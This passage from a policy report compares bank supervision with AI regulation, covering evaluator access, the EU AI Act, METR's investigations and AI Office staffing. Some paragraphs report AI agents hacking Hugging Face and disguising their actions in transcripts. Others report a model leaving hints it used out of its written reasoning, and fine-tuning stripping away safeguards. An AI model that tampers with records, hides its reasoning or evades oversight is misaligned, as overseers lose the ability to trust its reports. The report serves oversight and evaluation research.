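Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, got around this by using the Federal Reserve's 12 districts. They found from records of supervisors' time that the largest banks in a district received more attention than their size, complexity, risk and other characteristics would explain. Suppose two similar banks each have $20 billion of assets, but one is the second largest in its district and the other has a dozen larger banks in its district. The first will probably get more of the supervisors' time,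 mostly because of where it is. The researchers matched the largest banks in each district with similar banks that ranked lower by size in their own districts.

The banks that received more attention from supervisors had safer loans, less volatile results and less sensitivity to industry downturns. They did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits. In an earlier version of the study, Hirtle and colleagues looked at stock returns and found less risk but correspondingly lower returns, so shareholders may have earned less in exchange for the extra safety.

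This is good evidence that additional supervision reduces risk, though it has limits. The largest bank in a district might be more cautious for some other reason, such as its importance to local politicians. The study also compares more supervision with somewhat less, and it does not identify which part of supervision made the difference. All three researchers worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which itself supervises banks. Still, the result is more encouraging than that of the Indian experiment, in which doubling factory inspections barely improved compliance. This may be because bank examiners see internal records and can keep returning until a bank fixes a problem.

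### Examiners who grow close to their banks

An examiner who spends years with the same bank gets to know its business but may start to see things as its managers do. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. Beim interviewed about two dozen people and described a culture in which staff deferred to banks and hesitated to contradict their superiors. One supervisor said they had seen colleagues start taking the bank's side within three weeks. These were recollections after the crisis, so they cannot show how common the problem was or how much it affected decisions.

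*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) offers stronger evidence, though about whole agencies rather than individual examiners. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a schedule that neither the bank nor the examiner chooses. Federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The states' leniency was associated with more bank failures, and seemed to reflect concern for the local economy and, to some extent, differences in resources. The researchers found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

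Regulators try to limit such closeness by rotating supervisors. The OCC normally replaces the head of a large bank's team after five years, and the ECB appoints its coordinators for three to five. US law also bars senior examiners from working for a bank within a year of leaving government if they recently had a leading role in supervising it. Congress passed that rule in 2004 after an inquiry into Riggs Bank in Washington. The OCC's lead examiner for Riggs had advised against formal action over its weak anti-money-laundering controls and then taken a job at the bank.

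After a rotation, a new team leader may need a year or more to understand a very large bank. It still seems worth rotating the leader on a fixed schedule but staggering the other staff changes, so that someone on the team always remembers what the bank promised.

### What confidentiality protects and hides

CAMELS ratings and supervisory findings are confidential, and banks may not disclose them. Under the OCC's policy, banks generally may not reveal informal enforcement actions either.

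Examiners can demand information such as a bad forecast, but banks share it more willingly when it stays secret. If Marlow's depositors read that examiners doubted it could survive higher interest rates, they might withdraw their money and cause the failure the examiners wanted to prevent. Competitors could also use its plans, and shareholders could cite its admissions in lawsuits. US law also lets a bank give supervisors legally privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else.

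But secrecy also makes it hard to hold supervisors to account. If the OCC issued a finding about Marlow and then did nothing for three years, the public would probably learn of it only after the bank failed. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a year with few public orders means that banks are sound, that examiners resolved problems privately or that examiners missed them. The OCC did not publish even its internal manual on findings until it released a new version in August 2026 (OCC 2026). Banks also object to the secrecy. One commenter on the agencies' rule argued that examiners had used findings to make policy privately, bank by bank, instead of through public rules.

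Supervisors could publish more without releasing their examination files. The ECB, for example, publishes the extra capital it requires of most large banks after its annual review, but not the detailed examination work behind the figure. In a review of research on supervision, Hirtle and Kovner report that investors learn from supervisory disclosures, but that the effects of disclosure are hard to separate from those of other changes made at the same time. An authority could also publish how many findings are open, how old they are and how many are past due, without naming any bank. This would reveal long delays with little risk of starting a bank run.

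### What US agencies changed in 2025 and 2026

US agencies have recently narrowed what examiners can make a bank correct. The OCC and the FDIC proposed a rule on examiners' findings in October 2025 and finalized it in August 2026. It took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The Federal Reserve adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

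Examiners can now issue a finding only for a violation of banking law or for an imprudent practice that meets the test of material financial harm applied to Marlow. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) explains that examiners can describe lesser weaknesses in "supervisory observations", which do not have to be sent to the bank's board. The OCC's examiners cannot ask the bank for a plan to address an observation or track what it does. If Marlow had the same faulty model but owned few long-term bonds, examiners could probably record the fault only as an observation. The bank could then rely on that model to buy $4 billion of bonds the following year.

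The OCC has also applied the new approach to outstanding findings. It told banks in a letter of 27 February that it was reviewing those that had not yet led to enforcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026).

Ratings are changing in the same direction. The proposal in the Federal Register would end the "special consideration" that examiners give to management in the composite rating. Weak risk management would generally justify a management rating of 3 or worse only if it resulted in material financial risk. The proposal would also remove a bank's response to auditors' and supervisors' recommendations from the standard factors. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which coordinates the agencies, approved a final version on 4 December but only recommended that its members adopt it (FFIEC, 2026).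 The OCC will use the existing system until it adopts the new one, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

Supporters argue that examiners and bank boards have spent too much time on paperwork and too little on risks that could cause a bank to fail. The agencies cite the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 as a reason to concentrate on financial risk. Critics respond that management problems often appear before financial results worsen. Rossi (2026), in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, argues that the changes would cause supervisors to miss clear signs of trouble. Campbell (2026), in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire*, reported that banks, credit unions and supervisors also objected that the proposal left "material financial risk" undefined.

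The critics seem to have the stronger argument. The OCC and the FDIC said in their rule on findings that commenters had not shown a link between weak policies and later financial trouble. Yet the existing ratings, which give management heavy weight, have predicted failure better than balance sheets alone. The management component may not explain this, but it is a reason to test the new system on past failures before relying on it. The FFIEC acknowledged in its proposal that banks might neglect controls that no longer affect their ratings, though it expected the costs to be modest.

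The Federal Reserve is also reorganising its supervision into five regions, each under one leader, and plans to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards, according to *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026). It had already revised its separate rating system for large banks. *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (Campbell, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the Federal Reserve considered about 80% of banks with more than $100 billion of assets well managed, a sharp increase from 2024. Some of those banks may have improved, but the Federal Reserve changed the test between the two dates, and outsiders cannot rate the same banks under the old test because the examination files are secret.

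## Access to models, usage records and staff

Marlow's examiners could read the bank's internal records. An AI regulator may have much less access, perhaps only to the public chatbot. At the other extreme, it could read the provider's test results and question its engineers.

### Eight kinds of access

The table runs roughly from the shallowest access to the deepest. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and its internal activity consists of the values it computes while producing an answer.

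| Access | What it can show | What it leaves open | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public use | How the product answers anyone who asks | Whether a fault lies in the model or in the filters around it | Very little |
| Research interface with safeguards removed | What the model does without its filters | How often ordinary users get past the filters | Misuse by anyone who steals the login |
| Written reasoning | How the model seems to have reached an answer | Influences that the model does not write down | Competitors could train their own models on it |
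| Fine-tuning | How easily a customer could train the safeguards away | How the ordinary version behaves | It can leave behind a dangerous copy |
| Weights and internal activity | What changed inside the model | What people ask it | Theft of the whole model |
| Usage records | What real users ask and receive | Why the model answered as it did | Exposure of private conversations |
| Internal test results | What the provider knew, and when | Anything the provider never tested | Exposure of unreleased products and test methods |
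| Interviews with staff | Why the provider made its choices | Anything employees do not know or will not discuss | Disclosure of trade secrets that have nothing to do with the inquiry |

Regulators with deeper access still need the shallower kinds. A regulator that had only a model's weights could study the model for months without learning what responses users of the product receive.

### Testing one update

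Suppose a provider updates its model in June, and doctors soon complain that it recommends dangerous doses. The regulator wants to know whether the update made the model more likely to give dangerous medical advice.

With public access, a regulator's staff can put the same 2,000 medical questions to the old and new versions of a product. If the old version gives 20 dangerous answers and the new one gives 40, the rate has risen from 1% to 2%, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 0.25 to 1.75 percentage points. The product has almost certainly become worse at these questions. But staff can make this comparison only if the old version is still available, and providers often withdraw it. A regulator could require providers to keep old versions available for a year or two.

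Most products also have filters, which are separate programs that block some answers. Suppose a product gives 20 dangerous answers in a test before an update and 40 after it. Testing both versions through a research interface without filters can show whether the model or the filters changed. If the old version gives 60 dangerous answers there and the new one 120, the filters block two thirds in both cases, and the model itself has become worse. If both versions give 120, the update has weakened the filters.

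Test results depend on which safeguards the provider removes. Some providers keep a "helpful-only" version, trained to answer almost anything. Testing it would show what information the model can provide about lethal doses, but very little about how readily the public version would provide it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how Anthropic released one model in two forms in June. Claude Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. The public got Claude Fable 5, whose filters diverted questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A regulator who asked Fable 5 about a toxin might therefore have tested the weaker model instead.

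The model's written reasoning could suggest a cause. Suppose the new version often notes, before giving a dangerous dose, that the user claims to be a nurse, while the old version rarely did. Staff should delete the claim from the questions and see whether the dangerous answers stop, because models often leave out what influenced them. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers added hints to test questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only 25% of the time.

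Fine-tuning would be more useful for studying companies that customise the model, such as health app makers. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with 10 training examples, for less than $0.20. If both versions of the medical model lose their safeguards that easily, the update did not create the weakness.

Access to internal activity could show whether the update weakened the process that makes the model refuse. Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusals in 13 openly available models depended largely on a single pattern of internal activity. Engineers could look for a similar pattern in both versions of the model. The comparison would help to explain the change, but the behavioural tests have already detected it, and a thief who copied the weights would have the provider's whole product. The regulator could probably do without the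 weights for this question.

None of these tests shows how many people received dangerous advice. For that the regulator needs usage records. Suppose reviewers find dangerous advice in 4 of 20,000 medical conversations from before the update and 8 of 20,000 from after it. The rate seems to have doubled, but a gap of that size would appear by chance roughly 4 times in 10 even if nothing had changed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, reviewers need about this many conversations with each version:

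*n* ≈ 7.84 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2 to 4 in 10,000 takes about 118,000 conversations in each of the two samples being compared. The test needed only 2,000 questions because testers chose hard ones, on which the model fails far more often.

Users can change at the same time as the model. If the provider launched a health app in the same month as the update, sicker people may have begun asking harder questions. The provider could control for this by running real questions from before the update through both versions. This would give the regulator a fair comparison on realistic questions, which requires both usage records and model access.

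Internal test results might show that the provider had measured the same increase before release. An engineer might say in an interview that the company had rewarded the model for refusing less because users complained. This evidence could matter a great deal for a penalty, since Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines only for intentional or negligent breaches. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report using existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

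### Summarising usage without reading conversations

A regulator that collected 236,000 medical conversations with chatbots would hold very sensitive information about people's illnesses. Providers have developed ways to study usage without showing individual conversations to analysts.

Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in December 2024. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups with too few users, and another model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Analysts see only the descriptions that pass. In a test on nearly 20,000 invented conversations whose topics Anthropic already knew, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. In real use, it revealed a network of accounts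 using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although no single conversation stood out.

Other published results concern health more directly. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues used software to label about 1.1 million conversations without anyone reading the users' messages, and classed 5.7% of messages as about health, fitness, beauty or self-care. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, over a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Clinicians who graded the model's answers to sensitive conversations agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so even expert reviewers would disagree about many cases of dangerous advice.

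These methods work better for common topics than for rare harms. Suppose 200 in a million medical conversations contain dangerous advice, and a classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It flags 180 real cases and about 5,000 false ones, so fewer than 4% of its flags are correct. If an update changes only the model's writing style, and the false-alarm rate rises to 0.6%, the classifier flags about 1,000 more conversations even though the model is no more dangerous. To correct for this, someone has to read a sample of the flagged conversations, which partly defeats the purpose of the system. A few reviewers could read them on the provider's premises with names removed.

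The rule against small groups can also hide faults, since a system that drops every group with fewer than 100 users will never show a fault that harmed only 30 people. Another weakness is that the provider runs the software and chooses the categories. A regulator could set the categories itself and secretly add a few hundred invented conversations containing dangerous advice. If the provider's count missed half of them, the regulator would know roughly how far to trust the rest of the count.

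### What the Commission can demand

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance, if the documents it obtained under Article 91 are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then request access to the model through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing.

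The wording seems broad enough to cover the model's written reasoning, a version without filters and even the weights, but the article names none of them. A provider could argue that the Commission needs only an ordinary interface, and could dispute the reasons the Commission must give for its request. The Commission can more easily request usage records and internal test results as documents under Article 91. Neither article gives officials the right to interview employees or search offices, which the Commission's competition investigators can do. The Act does not oblige engineers to attend a structured dialogue either.

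The Act leaves the detailed arrangements and conditions for evaluations to implementing rules, which must also cover how the Commission selects and involves experts who are independent of AI providers. The rules would be a good place to settle how long access lasts, how many questions testers can send, and whether a provider must restore an older version for comparison, because without such terms a provider could comply and still make the evaluation nearly useless.

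Sources disagree about the penalty for refusing access. Christoph gives a maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, gives the general maximum of 3% or €15 million. Article 101 supports Cornelißen's figure because it lists refused access among the breaches subject to that maximum.

The Code of Practice also requires providers that sign it to monitor their models after release. It suggests methods such as user feedback, rewards for reporting faults and privacy-preserving analysis of logs, and providers can choose among them. Providers must also give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not train on the evaluators' test data without permission. A model is exempt if the provider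 can show that it is about as safe as one it has already assessed.

This access to the model is fairly generous and is enough to run most of the medical tests above. But the Code does not require providers to show these evaluators their usage records or let them interview staff. Providers also decide which applicants qualify, although they must publish their criteria.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

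After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. OpenAI had planned for two days.

They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the models' full written reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data and rely on OpenAI to extract it.

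OpenAI had selected the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out the gaps, and on the third visit OpenAI supplied a much fuller set. METR then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to identify who had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. Any regulator that receives records from a provider could use the same check.

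Even complete records can be unreliable when agents can tamper with them. Agents had deliberately disguised their actions in over 7% of the transcripts, though only in small experiments that were easy to spot. The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators used roughly $400,000 of free credits to delegate much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They did not notice the model lying but could not rule it out, and it made several errors that they did not catch for some time.

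METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July. Fortune (2026) gives the starting date as 7 July, when most of the transcripts begin. The questions covered what the agents did and why. They did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how far the attackers got into OpenAI's systems, or whether the planned fixes would work. METR had proposed a broader inquiry into such incidents a day before the agreement. The Decoder reports that METR thought an investigation on that scale could take weeks or months.

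METR took no payment and could describe the scope and general terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the published version. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations of the models' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private report. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the text noted it. METR also admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some judgement calls in the drafting and redaction.

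The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did. It is much less useful for deciding whether OpenAI has fixed the problem, which is what a regulator would most need to know, because that question was outside the investigation's terms. Under Articles 91 and 92, the AI Office can choose its own questions.

### Testing by the EU's cybersecurity agency

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both, according to Cornelißen. The AI Act gives ENISA no power to demand a model, so the access presumably depended on the companies' consent. Mythos 5 is useful to test because testers can measure abilities that the public version's filters would hide.

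Such tests can show whether a model could break into the software of European hospitals or power companies, but usage records are needed to show how often customers try and how the provider responds. Cornelißen's account covers the access but not who set its terms or what ENISA may publish. ENISA's testers could still save the AI Office much work if the companies let them share the results. If the companies refused, the AI Office could request its own access under Article 92 and repeat the tests, though this would cause some delay.

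### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess training as well as finished models. Amodei cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Anthropic committed to the proposal at once, and Perez notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, committed his company on the day the essay appeared.

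Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six people received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

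| | Resident bank examiner | METR team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Works for | A public authority | A nonprofit |
| Basis for access | Law | The company's commitment |
| Can require a correction | Yes | No |
| Can publish its findings | Generally not | Yes, apart from redactions |

The best argument for embedding evaluators in AI companies is that a company's own reports are selective even when every sentence is true. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that, in Anthropic's reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An embedded evaluator could see the omitted material and observe the testing of a medical update as it happens, rather than reconstruct it after doctors complain.

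METR's earlier work suggests that it would use the access critically. In May, METR (2026) concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it drew on a small and poorly framed staff survey. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty, and that METR calculated from it that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, which readers of the public version could not have known.

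The same assessment shows the problem with secrecy. It took METR the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The work began two months before Anthropic announced the new access, so the new terms may not have governed all of it. Still, redactions hurt an evaluator more than confidentiality hurts a bank examiner, because the examiner can act on secret evidence, while an evaluator who cannot order anything has to persuade readers.

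*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR does not depend financially on the companies, and reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But it does depend on them for access, and its admission about the OpenAI investigation shows that this can influence what it writes. Bank examiners also grow close to the people they supervise, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

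In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public. This objection is weaker against a legal requirement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has also proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies cannot choose the most lenient one.

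Security is a more manageable objection. Each additional person with deep access adds a risk of leaks. Attackers stole a METR access key for public models this year and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and limits the most sensitive to the researchers directly involved, who use code names (METR, 2026). Having evaluators work on Anthropic's laptops should keep most of the data within the company, but it may also let the company see which files they open. That could be awkward in an investigation of its managers.

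The six METR employees given access to Anthropic's internal AI tools will not see everything, just as the OCC's much larger team inside JPMorgan Chase did not. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

Embedded evaluators seem worth having, mainly as a source of evidence for an authority that can act on it. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence they would need to stop a dangerous system. A law could let the authority assign the evaluators, forbid a company to remove them without the authority's consent, and require that the authority receive their unredacted reports. The AI Office could receive such reports without exposing trade secrets to competitors,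 because Article 78 of the AI Act already requires it to keep them confidential.

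## Staff, skills and money

AI Office staff would have to read those reports. Published figures for their number in 2026 range from about 35 to about 165, mostly because they count different groups.

### How many people work at the AI Office

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) gives the clearest staffing breakdown, which came from a Commission official. At the end of July, the office had 145 staff in six teams. The AI safety unit, which evaluates the most capable models, had 38, and the regulation and compliance unit had 34. The other four teams mostly support research and the use of AI in Europe.

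The lowest figures cover only the safety unit. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the unit's staff at 36 in the same week. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that earlier in the year Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a September *New York Times* report that gave about 40. People joining and leaving could easily explain differences this small.

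Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a combined figure of 71 for the safety and compliance units, one less than the sum of Soares's two figures.

The figure of 165 is the least reliable. *The Enforcement Desk* (Nair, 2026) counts 40 posts that the Commission was still advertising and gives no source for the other 125. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported a total of 125 in autumn 2025, so that number was probably out of date. If the office fills all 40 posts and nobody leaves, the July total of 145 would rise to about 185.

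The new posts depend on money the EU had not yet approved in the summer. According to Soares, the Commission had only proposed 38 more people, subject to the EU's 2027 budget, although ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press story, described the office as "now expanding" by that number. In its call for applicants, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the European Commission estimates about 40 openings in 2027 and reserves the right to postpone or stop recruitment. The office therefore started enforcing the Act with about 72 people, including managers and assistants, in the two units that do most of that work.

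### The British and American bodies

The UK AI Security Institute had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. The institute now says it has more than 100 technical staff. It began with £100 million, which was a starting fund and not an annual budget, so comparing it with the €46.5 million that Transformer reports for the AI Office is a poor guide to what each body spends in a year.

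The institute can use nearly all of its staff for research and testing because it has no law to enforce. The AI Office's 72 staff also have to write guidelines, answer complaints and prepare cases that may end up in court, so the office would need more people than the institute even if both had the same number of engineers.

Staff figures with clear dates are scarcer for the American bodies. The Commerce Department's testing centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, for which Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024, less than a tenth of the British starting fund. New York's AI office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, does not start its duties until January 2027, so any headcount now would predate its handling of reports.

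### Staff per company

People can make the AI Office look tiny or well staffed by choosing which staff to count. For example, if it supervises 12 providers of models with systemic risk, it has 3 staff per provider counting only the safety unit, 6 counting the compliance unit as well, and 12 counting the whole office.

The AI Office has 6 staff per provider, about a tenth of the roughly 65 examiners that the OCC, which supervises America's national banks, once had at JPMorgan Chase alone. JPMorgan is a fairer comparison than the OCC's average bank, because most of the OCC's banks are small and simple, and no frontier AI company is either. Across all its banks, the OCC had fewer staff per company than the AI Office. In 2023, before recent cuts, it had about 3,500 staff and supervised a little over 1,000 banks, or roughly 3.5 staff per bank.

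The OCC's staff total also includes its lawyers, economists and personnel department, while the AI Office can rely on the rest of the Commission for some of this work. A staffing ratio doesn't account for staff's access to information. Ten examiners with access to a bank's internal records may well learn more than thirty who can only request documents.

Staff per company is even less informative for medicines, because companies and national agencies do so much of the work. EMA has around 900 staff for all its tasks, and each member state has its own agency. In 2005, the year after the painkiller Vioxx left the market, the FDA office that monitored all drugs already on sale in the United States had roughly 100 people. The AI Office's two units would have about as many if the Commission filled all 40 new posts. However, drug safety staff could rely on a dictionary of drug reactions, decades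 of data and a named contact at every company, while the AI Office still has to build most of its equivalents.

### The jobs

Suppose doctors complain that a model has started recommending dangerous doses since an update. The table shows who would work on the case and which of the four job profiles in the Commission's call most closely matches each role.

| Job | Work on the case | Commission's profile |
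|---|---|---|
| Evaluation engineer | Tests the old and new versions and finds out whether the model or its filters changed | Technology specialist |
| Incident analyst | Merges duplicate reports, looks for a pattern and asks for usage figures | Operations specialist, in part |
| Investigator | Finds out what the provider knew before release | Technology specialist and legal officer, in a joint team |
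| Security specialist | Protects the provider's data and checks its logs for tampering | Technology specialist |
| Subject expert | Judges whether a dose is dangerous | Technology specialist |
| Lawyer | Writes demands and decisions that can survive an appeal | Legal officer, with a paralegal |

The technology profile covers ten specialisms, from interpreting what happens inside a model to forecasting and computer hardware. The European Commission does not say how many of the 40 posts will go to each profile, so the office could end up being good at testing models or at checking paperwork.

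Incident analysis is the weakest part of the call. Operations specialists would sort incoming messages and notice missed deadlines, but none of the profiles specifically lists experience in finding patterns in incident reports. Drug regulators employ many people with that experience, and some of them might be easier to recruit than AI engineers.

The six jobs are not interchangeable. If a provider reports that a model helped someone grow a pathogen while the office's only biological weapons specialist is on leave, extra lawyers could do little to assess the report.

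### Why hiring is difficult

Pay is the most obvious obstacle to hiring technical staff. Transformer found salaries at the EU AI Office of roughly $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, on which staff pay little tax. Technical workers at leading AI companies can earn over $1 million a year. EU pay scales are rigid, so the office cannot simply offer more to attract a particular candidate.

The new jobs are also temporary. They start with a one-year contract for "auxiliary tasks", which the Commission can extend to six years in total. The European Commission's *Legal Officer in the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology* (2026), a separate vacancy in the compliance unit, offered the same type of contract. After six years, an AI specialist on one of these contracts would have to find a different kind of post or leave. The OCC also moves the heads of its large-bank teams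 after five years, but they can take their experience to another team.

Transformer reported that hiring at the European Commission's AI Office took several months and that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Applications for the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty the following autumn. By the end of July 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser. Applications for the 2027 posts closed on 8 September, and candidates must also pass a standard EU selection test, so the office will probably spend much of its first year of enforcement with its existing staff.

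Applicants must also be EU citizens, which excludes most of the Americans, British, Canadians and Chinese who know frontier models well. Transformer reports pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, although András Baneth, a specialist in EU staffing, doubted that any fixed rule required it. A vacancy notice for the safety unit (European Commission, 2025) refers to a list of underrepresented member states, so the pressure is at least partly official. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface says that the pool of European AI experts is very small, and that many prefer the United States, London or Paris to Brussels.

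Britain's AI Security Institute avoided several of these problems. Its August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, offers £65,000 to £145,000, outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital jobs. The institute adds a "technical allowance" to an ordinary civil service salary. At the top level, the allowance is £70,395 on a base of £74,605, which almost doubles the pay. The government's generous pension contribution applies only to the base, which limits the cost.

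The institute can also hire people of any nationality. But staff need security clearance, for which they should normally have lived in Britain for five years, so a researcher coming straight from California could have difficulty. The institute also offers plenty of computing power and access to unreleased models, which may appeal to researchers more than another £10,000 would. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a *New York Times* story, reports that former OpenAI and Google employees staff the institute and that it is becoming a model for other countries. According to Transformer, at least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025.

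The European Commission could copy some of this without a new pay system. EU employment rules let it waive the citizenship requirement for contract staff, which it could do for a dozen specialists it cannot find in Europe. A faster recruitment test would cost even less. An allowance like Britain's would be harder to introduce, because the EU sets its pay in law and other departments would ask for the same.

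Hiring from AI companies can create conflicts of interest. People who have built frontier models know where to look for faults, but they may own shares in their former employer or hope to return. The Commission applies conflict-of-interest rules to these posts. But there are so few providers that a strict ban on working on a former employer's models could keep an engineer hired from Google from doing much of the job.

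### An estimate of the workload

One can roughly estimate how many staff an AI regulator needs by starting from its tasks. The numbers below are invented to show which ones matter to the estimate.

| Task | Number a year | Person-days each | Total person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review model releases (12 providers, 6 each) | 72 | 40 | 2,880 |
| Handle incident reports | 300 | 3 | 900 |
| Investigate serious cases | 6 | 150 | 900 |
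| Inspect providers | 12 | 100 | 1,200 |
| **Total** | | | **5,880** |

If one person works 200 days a year on these tasks, the regulator needs about 29 full-time staff to cover 5,880 person-days. Releases account for almost half of the work. If providers release twice as many models, the total rises to 8,760 person-days, or about 44 staff. Doubling incident reports would add fewer than 5 staff.

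Ireland's data protection authority, which oversees many American technology companies in Europe, provides a rough check on whether these times are realistic. It resolved 10,510 cases in a year while its staff grew from 213 to 251, according to Euronews (2025). At 200 working days a year each, that is between 4 and 5 staff-days per case, counting everyone in the office, so 3 days for an incident report is plausible. The authority still fell behind, receiving 581 more cases than it resolved.

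Forty person-days for a release looks low. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent about 138 person-days on its August assessment of Anthropic, the equivalent of two and a half people working for eleven weeks. That assessment covered the company's risk report rather than a single model, so the figure may overstate the work for a minor update. The inspection allowance of 100 person-days a year is even lower by banking standards. The OCC's 65 examiners at JPMorgan would have supplied about 13,000 person-days a year.

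| Assumption | Person-days | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 5,880 | 29 |
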